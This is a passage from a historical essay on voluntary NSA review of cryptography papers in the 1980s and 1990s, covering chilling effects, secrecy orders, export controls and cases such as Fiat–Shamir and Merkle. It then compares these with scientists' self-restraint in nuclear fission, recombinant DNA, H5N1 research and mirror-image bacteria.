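A chilling effect occurs when fear of trouble leads people to give up lawful research or publication beyond what a request covers. A student who chose another thesis topic to avoid the NSA would be an example. The two papers that authors agreed to edit don't count, because the NSA asked for those edits.

The clearest cases date from 1977, four years before voluntary review began. Meyer's letter led two Stanford students to let Hellman present their papers. It also led Rivest, one of the inventors of RSA, to stop sending out advance copies of the RSA paper on the advice of MIT's lawyers, according to Landau. Many people probably wanted a copy at the time, because Martin Gardner's column in the August 1977 issue of *Scientific American* had just introduced the system to the public. Rivest and his colleagues then decided to present the work at the Cornell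 conference after all, and started mailing the paper again.

The results came out in both cases. Fear changed who gave a talk and delayed a paper's distribution, which was a real loss for two students at the start of their careers but a small one for the field. Both cases followed a warning of prosecution, so they show how academics reacted to what looked like a legal threat. An invitation that they could decline may have worried them much less.

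An episode outside cryptography suggests how large that difference could be. Pierce notes that in August 1982 the State, Commerce and Defense Departments threatened penalties under the arms regulations and forced more than 100 unclassified papers out of an optical engineering symposium in San Diego. Officials later cleared many of them, but the threat had removed more than twice as many papers from one meeting as the NSA's scheme had reviewed up to then, and about fifty times as many as the scheme had changed.

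### Pressure through grants

Researchers who depended on federal grants had to worry about more than the NSA asking them to edit a paper. The NSF's computing division was already showing cryptography proposals to the agency, and by 1982 every other NSF division was informally doing the same, according to Wallerstein. Applicants therefore had to expect the NSA to read their plans long before there was a paper to review. Pierce cites a June 1981 report in a mathematicians' newspaper about a cryptographer who turned down an NSF grant because he feared that the NSA would control his funding and research. He may have continued the work without the grant, but it would have been harder.

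In April 1982 President Reagan added to this pressure by signing an executive order that required grantees to protect any information they believed should be classified. As Wallerstein points out, this left the first judgement to the researcher. A researcher without a security clearance could not know which results would damage American codes or help foreign ones. The safest course was to withhold anything doubtful, which would probably have been more than the government needed.

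An NSF advisory panel predicted in July 1981 that review before publication would harm "the ability and willingness" of Americans to stay at the forefront of public cryptology. It also worried that the NSF had too little money, and that the NSA would come to dominate the field by funding it.

Neither prediction had come true by 1983. Landau reports that the NSA had funded four grants and that the number of cryptology proposals to the NSF had risen by 10 percent, the same growth as in other areas of theoretical computer science. If many researchers had been leaving cryptography, proposals should have grown more slowly than in those other areas. But the invention of RSA had made cryptography unusually exciting, and without the NSA's interest it might have grown faster than the others. Landau thought two years was probably too short to tell.

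### What researchers said

Cryptographers disagreed about how much harm the NSA was doing. A subcommittee of the American Association of University Professors protested in 1982 that the review scheme and other government actions seriously infringed academic freedom. In 1988 Landau reported that some computer scientists found even voluntary submission chilling, and that others disliked the growing share of research money that came from the military. But she concluded that the community's early fears that the government would suppress research and that civilian funding would disappear had not come true.

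Davida had not changed his mind since his dissent from the Study Group's report. "The N.S.A. has bullied the academic community," he told Markoff in 1989. But he also said that the United States led the world in cryptographic research, and complained that it had no products. If he was right about that, the agency's pressure had hurt companies and their customers more than university researchers. Other researchers thought the government's concerns were reasonable and the arrangement workable.

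The relationship had certainly become friendlier. In January 1987 the US Army obtained a secrecy order on an invention by three Israeli computer scientists, Uriel Feige, Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir, a co-inventor of RSA. They had found a practical way for people to prove their identity without revealing the secret that proves it, so an eavesdropper or dishonest shopkeeper could not impersonate them afterwards. They had already described the invention in talks in Israel, Europe and the United States, but the order required them to warn every American who knew about it. Shamir had to ask the organisers of an upcoming conference what to do about his paper.

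Several American computer scientists and a *New York Times* reporter telephoned the NSA, and within two days the order was rescinded. Shamir was not officially notified for another month and a half. The NSA would not comment, but Landau reports that Shamir and others were convinced it had intervened. When Shamir gave his talk that May, to about 300 people, he thanked "the NSA guys" for their help.

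The researchers who asked the NSA for help can hardly have been terrified of it, but they were well connected and included scientists at Bell Labs, then one of the world's leading industrial laboratories. A student deciding whether to enter the field would have had nobody to call, and would have had reason to find the Army's order alarming even after it was withdrawn.

### Did the field keep growing?

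Cryptography outside the government did grow. Pierce describes new journals, conferences and university courses in the early 1980s, and more mathematicians working on the subject. A contractor's report for the NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, found that companies, universities and civilian agencies were still making progress "despite policy restrictions". An article in *CRYPTOLOG 126* (1994), an issue of the NSA's in-house magazine, remarked on the "ever-increasing mathematical sophistication" of cryptographers and code-breakers outside the agency.

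These are descriptions rather than yearly totals, but they are consistent with the rise in submissions to the NSA. Together they make a severe chill unlikely, though they do not rule out a moderate one. Banks and businesses wanted better codes for reasons unrelated to the NSA, and American exports of cryptographic devices rose from $800,000 in 1978 to $1.8 million in 1979, according to figures cited by Pierce. Suppose that such demand would have doubled the amount of research, but fear prevented a tenth of that work. Research would still have grown by 80 percent, and an observer counting conferences would not have noticed the loss.

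Some of the growth also took place abroad. Landau had warned in 1983 that restricting American work would not stop researchers in other countries, and the Israeli identity scheme is an example of what they could do. The worldwide count of papers could therefore have kept rising even while some Americans moved to safer subjects.

The chilling effect is hardest to detect when researchers switch topics, because they leave no withdrawn paper or refused grant behind. The obvious topic to avoid was factoring large numbers into primes, since a fast method would break RSA. Landau asked whether the NSA meant to suppress work on factoring, but the agency was paying for such research, which suggests that it wanted the results. The funding doesn't show whether researchers felt equally free to work on the problem without the NSA's money.

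### What a better measurement would need

To measure compliance, an investigator would need a list of everyone the NSA invited and everything they wrote, including technical reports and abandoned drafts. The investigator would also need to know, for each paper, whether the author sent it to the NSA, whether the agency would have received it anyway, what the agency asked for and what the author then did. Some of this information could come from the NSA's files, but the rest would have to come from the authors. Reviewers with security clearances could then read a sample of the papers that were not sent and judge how many the agency would have wanted to change. Without that review, even a high submission rate might mean only that people with harmless papers were willing to share them.

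Measuring a chill is harder, because it requires an estimate of what cryptographers would have done if the NSA had left them alone. One method is to compare cryptography with a similar subject that the agency ignored:

estimated effect = growth in cryptography − growth in the comparison subject

With Landau's figures for grant proposals, this gives 10 percent minus 10 percent, or no effect. Theoretical computer science is a natural comparison because the same people often worked in both fields. But a researcher who left cryptography for another branch of theory would lower the figure for cryptography and raise the one for theory, so the method would count the loss twice. Cryptographers in Israel or Europe could serve as a second comparison, although they too published at American conferences and sometimes applied for American patents.

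The field's small size makes a chilling effect even harder to detect. If researchers published 100 papers a year, a 10 percent drop would be ten papers, and the total could easily vary that much from year to year by chance. Detecting a drop of that size would take many years of data, and computers, commercial demand and grant funding were all changing over those years.

Interviews could reveal effects that don't show up in the totals, provided they included people who had left the field or never entered it. Landau and Markoff mostly heard from established researchers, who had the least to fear. An investigator would do better to question graduate students, in confidence and soon after they had chosen their topics. The investigator would need to ask which policy had put them off, not just whether the NSA had, because the voluntary scheme operated alongside grant reviews, secrecy orders and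 the arms regulations. Ending the voluntary scheme would not have brought back a student who avoided cryptography for fear of prosecution under the arms regulations.

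## Why did voluntary review of cryptography lose its hold?

Voluntary review lost its hold because the researchers who cooperated with the NSA were no longer the only people who could release the knowledge. By the mid-1990s, strong ciphers were on sale in many countries and free on the internet, and the government relied mainly on export licences to slow their spread. Nobody seems to have announced an end to the review scheme itself. The Study Group had recommended a two-year trial, but a panel of the Association for Computing Machinery, or ACM (1994), found the scheme still running after fourteen years, and the National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996) described it as still in effect.

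### What had made review workable

Voluntary review had worked when the field was so small that most researchers knew one another. The NSA's own use of codes also helped, as Wallerstein pointed out in 1982, because it meant the agency's staff could judge papers competently. He thought the government would find it far harder to judge papers in other sciences. The NSA's reviewers remained competent, but the field grew, which the agency had expected to make a "blockbuster" paper more likely.

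### Researchers abroad

An NSA employee attended Eurocrypt, a cryptography conference held in Hungary in May 1992, and reviewed it for the agency's in-house magazine. Of the 88 papers submitted, 14 came from the United States, 13 from Germany and 12 from Japan. Only 30 of the 240 people on a preliminary list had American addresses. These figures probably understate the American share of the field, since a European conference attracts more Europeans. But many cryptographers now worked in cities like Munich and Tokyo, where they had little reason to send a draft to an American spy agency.

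The American government had helped to train code-breakers outside its own ranks. In 1977 it adopted the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher designed by IBM with changes recommended by the NSA, and published the design. Manufacturers then sold DES equipment around the world, and outside code-breakers learned their skills by attacking the cipher. The ACM panel suggested that, with hindsight, intelligence officials might consider publishing DES a serious error.

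In 1990 two Israeli researchers, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, published a powerful general attack called differential cryptanalysis. It compares how a cipher encrypts pairs of slightly different messages and uses the differences to work back towards the key. Don Coppersmith, one of IBM's designers, disclosed in 1994 that they had known about the attack since the 1970s but had kept it secret after discussions with the NSA. According to the National Research Council, some of the NSA's changes to DES appear to have strengthened it against this attack. The attack stayed secret for about sixteen years, until Biham and Shamir, who had never agreed to withhold anything, discovered it independently.

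### The Fiat–Shamir secrecy order

Foreign work was also hard to restrain by law, as the Army discovered in 1987. On 9 July 1986 Shamir and his colleagues Uriel Feige and Amos Fiat, of Israel's Weizmann Institute, applied for a US patent on a method of proving identity. Eleven days later Trachtman (1986), in *Efficient identification and signature schemes*, announced Fiat and Shamir's paper on Usenet, a network that copied messages between thousands of computers. That summer the inventors also presented the work at the International Congress of Mathematicians in Berkeley and at a cryptography conference in Santa Barbara.

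In a simplified version of the method, a smart card holds a secret number *s*. A public register lists *v*, the remainder when *s*² is divided by *n*, a product of two large primes that nobody can recover. To prove its identity, the card picks a random number *r* and sends the remainder when *r*² is divided by *n*. The card reader then requests either *r* or *r* × *s*, squares the answer and checks it against *r*² or *r*² × *v*. An impostor can prepare for either request but not both, because dividing one answer by the other would give *s*. Each round catches an impostor half the time, so the chance of passing 20 rounds is about one in a million. An eavesdropper sees only one answer per round and learns nothing about *s*. The full method checks several secrets at once and is about a hundred times faster than identification based on RSA.

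The method proves who someone is but does not hide messages, so it posed little threat to an agency that reads foreign communications. But the patent application mentioned "potential military applications", which obliged the Patent Office to send it to all the defence agencies. The Army asked for a secrecy order, and the Patent Office issued one on 6 January 1987, three days before its deadline. According to Tech Monitor, Shamir described a letter threatening him with prosecution if he disclosed his findings. The NSA's cryptologists knew that the work was foreign and already public, but Landau reports that nobody had told them about the order.

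The order was almost impossible to obey. Shamir had to give the Commissioner of Patents the names of all the foreigners who had learned of the work, but he and his colleagues had already lectured on it in several countries. He also had to ask the organisers of a New York conference to destroy their copies of his paper. He told them that the Weizmann Institute would probably appeal, since Israelis had done the work in Israel with Israeli money.

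The government withdrew the compulsory order after researchers telephoned the NSA. The official reason was that the inventors were not American citizens. Defense Department spokesmen said that the Army's evaluators would not have requested the order if they had known this or known that the work was already public. Landau thinks the government would probably have withdrawn it even without the NSA's involvement. She suggests that the agency may have stepped in to stay on good terms with researchers, because it is easier to follow the competition "if they send you their papers". If so, the NSA helped lift the order to protect its voluntary arrangement with them.

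### Ralph Merkle's ciphers

In 1989 Xerox complied with an NSA request about a paper by Ralph Merkle, but the paper came out anyway. Merkle, one of the two students who had stood silently beside Hellman in 1977, now worked at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, where he had designed two ciphers called Khufu and Khafre. He had also designed Snefru, a method of computing a short fingerprint of a file, which would reveal whether someone had tampered with a downloaded program.

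IBM had designed DES to run on special chips. Merkle estimated that in ordinary software it was five to ten times slower than an equally secure cipher designed for software. His cipher Khufu encrypts a message by repeatedly looking up numbers in tables made from the user's key and combining them with the message. A Sun workstation could encrypt four to eight million bits a second with it. With software that fast, users would not need a chip, and customs officers would have no physical product to stop at the border.

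Merkle's paper had been circulating for several months before the NSA heard of it. Xerox reported that the agency then made a request about the paper, though the NSA had no record of one. After the reported request, Xerox would not let Merkle submit the paper to a journal. A colleague who had reviewed it was worried about the restriction and gave a copy to John Gilmore, a computer consultant in San Francisco. Gilmore had already publicised Merkle's ciphers on 28 June in a Usenet message, *Ralph Merkle's new cryptosystems* (1989).

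On 13 July, in *Merkle's "A Software Encryption Function" now published and available* (1989), Gilmore offered to sell a printed copy of the paper to anyone for $10. He did this because the export rules exempted published information that anyone could buy. About twenty minutes later he posted the full text on Usenet, which carried it to more than 8,000 sites around the world. On 14 August another user, Cunningham, posted it again in *the recent uproar* (1989).

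Gilmore and Xerox disagreed about why the company had given way. Gilmore had heard that the NSA had threatened to stop buying from a division of Xerox. William Spencer, Xerox's vice president for research, told Markoff that it was a business decision and had "nothing to do with N.S.A. pressure". Gilmore's account was second-hand, but a supplier may worry about losing a large customer's orders even without a threat.

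Merkle's own wishes are also unclear. Gilmore wrote that Merkle wanted people to have the ciphers but had not asked him to post the paper. Merkle then sent a short letter to the Usenet sites saying that he disagreed with what Gilmore had done, although, as a Xerox employee, he could hardly have praised it in public. Gilmore had broken no law, and Xerox did not sue him. Merkle presented the ciphers at a conference the following year. The NSA's request had kept his paper out of a journal for some months, but the dispute led *The New York Times* to report on it.

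In September 1994 someone posted the source code of RC4, a cipher that RSA Data Security had kept as a trade secret, through a service that removed the sender's name. *NYT/Markoff article on RC4* (1994) recounts that the company called this "a gross abuse of the Internet". The code leaked even though RSA Data Security had a strong commercial reason to guard it.

### Encryption for sale

Businesses wanted cryptography regardless of what the NSA thought of academic papers. By the early 1980s American banks were moving about $400 billion a day by computer, according to a figure Pierce cites. By 1986 the NSA itself had certified more than 400 products that used DES, and by 1991 Apple, IBM, Microsoft and AT&T had all bought digital-signature technology from RSA Data Security.

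The NSA had good reason to worry more about the widespread use of encryption than about knowledge of how it worked. The ACM panel explains that most of the world's messages still travelled unencrypted, so intelligence agencies could pick out the interesting ones as they arrived. This would be much harder if every fax machine used even a weak cipher. A published paper did little to hinder the agencies until somebody turned it into a widely used product. The government could delay products by law, at least when companies wanted to sell them abroad.

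Companies needed a licence to export most encryption products, and the NSA advised the departments that issued them. In 1996 the arms regulations still covered most products with keys longer than 40 bits, according to the National Research Council. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, few enough for a well-equipped agency to try them all. Each extra bit doubles the number of values, so trying every 56-bit DES key takes 65,536 times as much work. Licence applications also helped the NSA keep track of systems that it might need to break.

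The NSA presented the export rules as a light burden. In June 1992 it told a *Houston Chronicle* reporter in writing that it approved more than 90 percent of the encryption products the State Department referred to it, and that it had no role in limiting the strength of the codes Americans used at home (Abernathy 1992, *The NSA Papers*). But a high approval rate is weak evidence that the rules did little, because companies may not have applied for licences they expected the government to refuse. Export rules could also affect codes at home, since a company that sold worldwide might prefer to make one weak product for all its customers rather than a separate strong one for Americans.

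In June 1991 Philip Zimmermann, a Colorado programmer with no foreign sales to lose, released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program that let anyone with a personal computer encrypt email. Supporters posted it on American computer networks, and copies soon appeared abroad. PGP used RSA, which American academics had published in the 1970s, and from 1992 it also used IDEA, a Swiss cipher with a 128-bit key. *Slouching towards crypto* quotes William Crowell, a senior NSA official, as saying that personal computers would need 8.6 trillion times the age of the universe to try every such key. A code-breaker might find a shortcut, such as a faster way to factor large numbers or a flaw in the program. The government investigated Zimmermann for possible export violations from 1993 but dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him.

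In 1992 Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, asked the State Department for permission to publish a cipher called Snuffle. The department replied that he would need an arms-export licence. He sued in 1995, and the following year a federal judge ruled that program code was speech and that the licence requirement was an unconstitutional prior restraint. An appeals panel agreed in May 1999, but the appeals court withdrew the panel's decision so that more judges could rehear the case.

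The Commerce Department loosened the rules in January 2000, before that hearing. Companies could now export ordinary commercial encryption of any strength to most countries after a technical review. Programmers could post publicly available source code if they notified the government. The lawsuit was only one reason for the change. American software companies had also lobbied hard against rules that did not bind many of their foreign competitors.

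The NSA's own policy had been changing too. *NSA's Efforts to Secure Private Sector Telecommunications Infrastructure* (2015) dates the shift to the mid-1990s, when the agency moved from delaying the use of cryptography in communications networks to helping secure them. But the agency remained interested in weak codes, and in the 2000s it promoted an algorithm that its own code-breakers could defeat.

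### Refusal or loss of control?

Submissions to the NSA rose to more than 500 by 1988, which suggests that review did not fail because people stopped agreeing to it. If it had, the important disclosures should also have come from authors who had rejected the agency's advice. Some mathematicians did refuse to take part, but the ACM panel found in 1994 that academics did not feel imposed upon, and that authors had sometimes withheld work at the NSA's request.

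The individual cases also suggest that the NSA's main problem was loss of control. Xerox withheld Merkle's paper, IBM kept quiet about differential cryptanalysis, and Shamir had begun to comply with the secrecy order when the government withdrew it. But Gilmore had made no promise to the NSA or Xerox. He was a holdout, someone who can release something and either refuses a request to withhold it or never receives one. By 1989 the NSA could not have found all the holdouts, let alone persuaded them.

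Refusal still played a part. The colleague who gave Merkle's paper to Gilmore did so because of the restriction, so the request helped cause the leak. Even if people are just as willing to cooperate, a secret is much harder to keep when more of them have it. Suppose each person with a copy independently has a 99 percent chance of keeping it private. If 36 people have copies, the chance that nobody releases it is about 70 percent. With 100 people it falls to about 37 percent, and with 300 to about 5 percent. Computer networks also made each failure more serious, because a single holdout could now reach thousands of readers overnight.

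### Little to object to

Review may also have faded because reviewers rarely found anything worth stopping. The NSA employee at Eurocrypt wrote that "almost nothing" there would interest the agency, and called this "good news". None of the 34 talks proposed a new cipher system or described a novel attack on an old one. The employee hoped that Shamir and other absent researchers had stayed away because they had run out of ideas. If the other papers the NSA saw were similar, the agency had little reason to press for more, and researchers had little reason to campaign against a scheme that hardly affected them.

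This could explain why the scheme attracted so little attention in its later years, but it does not show that the NSA had stopped worrying about cryptography. In the year of that conference, AT&T announced a telephone that encrypted calls with DES, the first such device from a major corporation for a mass market. In April 1993 the government, worried about losing its ability to wiretap, proposed a rival chip with spare keys that officials could use to listen in. Reviewing new papers could not have stopped AT&T's telephone, because the government had published the cipher inside it fifteen years earlier.

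## Have scientists persuaded one another to withhold results in other fields?

Scientists in physics and biology have persuaded one another to hold back work, but the restraint rarely lasted unless an institution took it over. Physicists tried and failed in 1939 to agree not to publish research on nuclear fission, then succeeded in 1940. Biologists put off certain genetic engineering experiments for seven months from July 1974, and influenza researchers paused work on a dangerous virus for a year from January 2012. Since December 2024, another group of biologists has been urging colleagues not to build mirror-image bacteria, which nobody yet knows how to make.

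Most of the people asking were specialists, so they could explain the danger to colleagues who could check it. The NSA could not do that with cryptographers. But only the physicists relied mainly on private requests, and the biologists mostly asked colleagues to halt experiments rather than withhold results.

### Szilard's appeals in 1939

When a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, the nucleus releases energy and a few more neutrons. If enough of these neutrons split other nuclei, they start a chain reaction, which can drive a power station or a bomb. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard thought of such a reaction in 1933, five years before anyone discovered that uranium could split. In *Scientists with a secret*, Weart uses the letters, cables and memories of those involved to reconstruct what Szilard did about it.

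Szilard took out a patent and persuaded the British government to keep it secret. In 1935 he proposed that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with one another. The leading British physicists thought his nuclear reaction would not work, and they were right about the mechanisms he then had in mind. They also suspected him of wanting the patent for money.

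Szilard was living in New York without a job when news of fission arrived there in January 1939. He asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep fission work secret. Fermi answered "Nuts!" Both men wanted to be cautious, but Fermi thought this meant playing down an unlikely possibility, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst and preparing for it.

On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, whose group in Paris was also studying fission. He explained that a chain reaction might lead to extremely dangerous bombs and that physicists might need to stop publishing. He did not ask Joliot-Curie to do anything yet, and wrote only to explain a cable he might send later. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot-Curie, and mentioned his own work on fission but not secrecy. The French now knew they had a competitor who showed no sign of holding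 back. No cable came, so they assumed Szilard had dropped the idea, and in March they published their finding that fission releases neutrons.

The most useful fact still secret was the average number of neutrons each fission releases. A chain reaction keeps going only if at least one of them splits another nucleus. That means half the neutrons must do so if each fission releases two, 40 percent if it releases 2.5 (roughly the true figure), and a quarter if it releases four. The Columbia physicists estimated about two, which made a chain reaction look barely possible.

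Fermi and Szilard had sent their own papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops invaded what remained of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and another Hungarian refugee, Edward Teller, then pressed Fermi for secrecy. Fermi hated the idea but went along with the majority and asked the journal to delay printing. When the French paper appeared, he thought there was nothing left to protect. Szilard replied that if the Americans kept withholding their results, Joliot-Curie would have to do the same, because they could read his results without sharing theirs. They left the decision to George Pegram, a senior Columbia physicist, who was slow to make it.

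While Pegram deliberated, Szilard's friends organised a proper agreement. Victor Weisskopf cabled Hans Halban, a close friend who worked with Joliot-Curie, and proposed that physicists keep sending papers to journals, which would record the date but not print them. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately. Physicists could then keep quiet without losing credit for a discovery, which removed one of the main reasons to refuse. Two leading British physicists, Patrick Blackett and John Cockcroft, promised support. A Washington group agreed to withhold future papers, and Niels Bohr went along despite doubting that secrecy could work.

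The French cabled around 5 April that the proposal was "very reasonable" but came "too late", because American newspapers had already reported on the Washington group's work. Szilard answered that those experiments were harmless and asked again. Joliot-Curie replied that he wanted to publish.

*Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the US government's account of the bomb project, attributes Joliot-Curie's refusal to a letter that the *Physical Review* had printed before all the Americans joined. Weart's evidence suggests that he had several other reasons. He believed in open science and expected nuclear power long before any bomb. He feared that rivals would publish first and that his group would then struggle to raise money. He also doubted that the pact would hold, since as far as he knew its only backers were two refugees loosely attached to Columbia. A letter from Fermi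 or Bohr might have reassured him, but Fermi did not believe in the pact.

Pegram then decided that secrecy was hopeless, and the Columbia papers appeared after a delay of less than a month. On 22 April the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission, which was too high and made a chain reaction look easier than it was. Physicists in Britain and Germany wrote to their governments, which began to support research on uranium.

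Weart calls this attempt at secrecy a disastrous failure that had come within an inch of success. It plausibly did come that close, because only Paris and Columbia were then doing the crucial experiment. But silence would probably have brought a delay rather than lasting secrecy. By February 1940, physicists in America, France, Germany and the Soviet Union had all worked out that a reactor was possible with the right materials, although the published figures had helped them.

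### The journal committee of 1940

When war broke out in September 1939, scientists in France, Germany and Britain stopped publishing on fission, but Americans mostly continued. Szilard asked a government committee on uranium to do something about secrecy, and suggested extra pay for young physicists who gave up a publication before they had established their reputations. By April 1940, the only response had been an admiral's suggestion that the physicists censor themselves.

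Szilard had already asked the *Physical Review* in February to hold back his own paper, which contained detailed calculations for a reactor. He then persuaded Herbert Anderson, one of Fermi's graduate students, to withhold a thesis that was in proof.

Anderson and Fermi had also measured how readily carbon absorbs neutrons. A reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them, and their measurement showed that carbon would work. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish it, and Fermi lost his temper. Pegram, who had changed his mind since 1939, then asked him the same thing, and Fermi complied.

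In late May Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper suggesting that uranium in a reactor would turn into a new element that could also split. The element was plutonium, and Turner had described the easiest route to a bomb without realising it. Szilard replied that his own paper was secret, which implied an official policy that did not exist, and Turner asked the journal to delay publication of his paper.

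Nobody had made such a request to Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson at Berkeley. On 15 June the *Physical Review* published their discovery of neptunium, the element that forms on the way from uranium to plutonium. They had not connected their work with fission, so they had no reason to ask anyone whether to publish it. For the same reason, private requests to known fission researchers could not have stopped the paper.

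Protests from physicists as far away as Britain helped Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin set up a more systematic arrangement. Breit had recently joined the National Academy of Sciences, and after long talks with Szilard he proposed that the academy control publication on fission. *The Smyth Report* dates his proposal to April, while Weart puts it around the beginning of June. The academy made Breit chairman of a subcommittee, and he asked journal editors to send it any relevant papers before printing them. The subcommittee let harmless papers through and showed the others only to a limited number of researchers. Breit told the authors that he expected to publish their papers eventually, with the original dates.

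Gregory Breit recalled in an interview, summarised in AIP's *Gregory Breit* (1975), that he named the subcommittee after isotopes to avoid mentioning uranium. He recruited Fermi and others without official clearance, but left out Szilard because some people were prejudiced against him. By then the scheme no longer depended on Szilard. Ernest Lawrence, the head of the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed it six months earlier, but the country was now "essentially on a war basis".

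Within weeks the committee controlled all American publication on fission, though no law required anyone to obey it. It had a great advantage over the NSA's later scheme, which relied on each author to submit papers to the agency. Breit needed only a few editors to cooperate, and they would see papers even from people who had never heard of the danger. TIME reported that the academy later extended "voluntary censorship" to all American scientific journals, and that the *Physical Review* had so little open research left that it published half as many issues.

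The army's Manhattan Project then brought most of the work under official secrecy. The *Physical Review* published the papers on the discovery of plutonium in April 1946, according to APS News (2024). The restraint that physicists began in 1940 therefore lasted almost six years, though legal secrecy maintained it for most of that time.

### Did the silence mislead Germany or alert the Soviet Union?

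Weart thinks publishing the carbon figure could conceivably have changed the course of the war. Later in 1940 Walther Bothe and a colleague in Heidelberg measured neutron absorption in graphite, a form of carbon, and wrongly concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons. German physicists turned to heavy water, which was very scarce, and never had enough for a working reactor. The French and Soviet groups did not seriously consider carbon.

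Bothe's error probably came from impurities in his graphite. Silence did not cause it, but publishing Fermi's figure would have shown German physicists that something was wrong. Another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, suggested in 1941 that impurities were the explanation. Army officials still preferred heavy water, partly because they thought sufficiently pure graphite would cost too much. So the secrecy probably prolonged the mistake, but it is much less clear that it kept Germany from building a bomb. A working reactor would have been only one step, and Germany never put anything like the Manhattan Project's resources into the rest.

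The Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov concluded from the absence of fission papers in foreign journals that the Americans were working on a bomb. In 1940 he had helped discover that uranium sometimes splits without being hit by a neutron, and the *Physical Review* had printed a short report. Early in 1942, while serving in the air force, he looked through foreign journals in a library in Voronezh to see how other physicists had responded. He found no response, and the well-known fission researchers had stopped publishing on the subject. In April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme.

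Flerov's letter was not the first warning, since Soviet spies had already obtained British plans for a bomb in the autumn of 1941, but it may have helped persuade officials to restart nuclear research in September 1942. Breit's committee was also only partly responsible for the missing papers, because the United States was at war by 1942 and official secrecy would have kept them out of the journals anyway. Flerov's inference still shows how successful restraint can backfire. When everyone in a busy field stops publishing at once, an attentive outsider can infer that the field is important.

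### Recombinant DNA, 1974–75

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in some rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a cancer researcher at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, heard about the plan from one of Berg's students and telephoned Berg to object. Berg was annoyed at first, but he consulted other scientists and put the experiment off. Pollack's private appeal worked because he made it before the experiment and to the person who could stop it.

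Two years later Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen showed an easy way to join DNA from different organisms and copy it in bacteria. Private calls could not reach everyone who might now use the method. In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues, including Boyer and Cohen, published a letter backed by the National Academy of Sciences. They asked scientists everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria new antibiotic resistance or new toxins, and joining DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. They also asked for an international meeting and official guidelines.

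No scientist is known to have carried out a deferred experiment during the pause. Nobody inspected laboratories, though, so it is safer to call compliance "near-complete" than "universal". The request was fairly easy to accept, since it covered two kinds of experiment, allowed other genetic research to continue and came with a promise of a meeting within months. Several signatories were also giving up work they could have done themselves.

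About 150 people met at Asilomar, in California, in February 1975. Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel-winning geneticist, feared that temporary guidelines would become law, and James Watson, who had signed the letter, now wanted to lift the pause. Most participants agreed to replace the pause with safety precautions that were stricter for experiments with higher estimated risk, and to keep deferring the most dangerous experiments. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued guidelines that its grantees had to follow. The NIH relaxed them over the following years as the feared harms did not appear.

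Researchers are known to have broken the official rules at least once. In 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, competing with other laboratories to clone the insulin gene, used a piece of carrier DNA before the NIH had certified it. The team destroyed the clones and started again with an approved carrier. The incident suggests that researchers fully complied with the 1974 moratorium partly because it was short, since few of them lost an important race in those seven months.

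### H5N1 influenza, 2011–13

By 2011 the bird flu virus H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passed from person to person. That year teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin made versions that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. They submitted papers to *Science* and *Nature*.

In December the US government's biosecurity advisers, who had no power to block publication, recommended that the teams publish their conclusions without the details needed to repeat the work. The teams and journals reluctantly agreed to wait, on condition that public health researchers could get the missing details. But there was no system for deciding who should receive them, and officials could not easily build one that complied with export and disclosure laws.

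On 20 January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other influenza researchers announced a 60-day pause on experiments that might make the virus spread more easily. In February participants at a World Health Organization meeting, most of them influenza experts, favoured full publication after a further delay. In March, after both teams had revised their papers, the American advisers reconsidered and backed publication of Kawaoka's unanimously and of Fouchier's by twelve votes to six. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. The Dutch government had required Fouchier to get an export licence before sending off his final version, which he did under protest.

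The advice therefore delayed one paper by about four months and the other by about six, but both still included all their essential methods. The research pause lasted longer than planned. The scientists ended it in January 2013, except for laboratories in countries such as the United States that had not yet settled their rules. The Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* links this pause to later American policies on research that makes pathogens more dangerous. From October 2014 to December 2017, the US government refused to fund some of this work.

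Experts never agreed about how dangerous the papers were. Supporters thought knowing the mutations would help countries watch for them in wild birds, and critics thought terrorists or careless laboratories might recreate the virus. Two founding members of the advisory board recall in *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma* that informed people on both sides of such disputes often could not agree because weighing risks against benefits involves values as well as facts. More evidence would not necessarily have settled this dispute.

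### Mirror-image bacteria since 2024

All known life builds its proteins from "left-handed" molecules and its DNA from "right-handed" ones. Chemists can make mirror-image versions of many of these molecules, and a mirror bacterium would be made entirely of them. Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, argue that immune systems and natural predators might fail to recognise such a bacterium, because they identify molecules partly by shape. It could then infect people, animals and plants and spread uncontrollably through the environment.

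The 38 scientists asked that nobody create mirror organisms "unless compelling evidence emerges" that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. They wanted funders to refuse such projects and governments to stop anyone from making a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins. They proposed no new limits on the individual mirror molecules that might make useful drugs. Several of the scientists had hoped to create mirror bacteria themselves, according to JCVI's *Researchers call for global discussion about possible risks from “mirror bacteria”* (2024). They had given up that goal before asking others to do the same.

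The appeal spread quickly, and nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a similar statement at a February 2025 meeting at Asilomar. A few months later, two of the original 38 wrote in Think Global Health that, as far as they knew, all research aimed at mirror bacteria had stopped. *Mirror life at the crossroads* describes a symposium in Tokyo where researchers who build artificial cells watched a video letter from James Smith, another of the 38.

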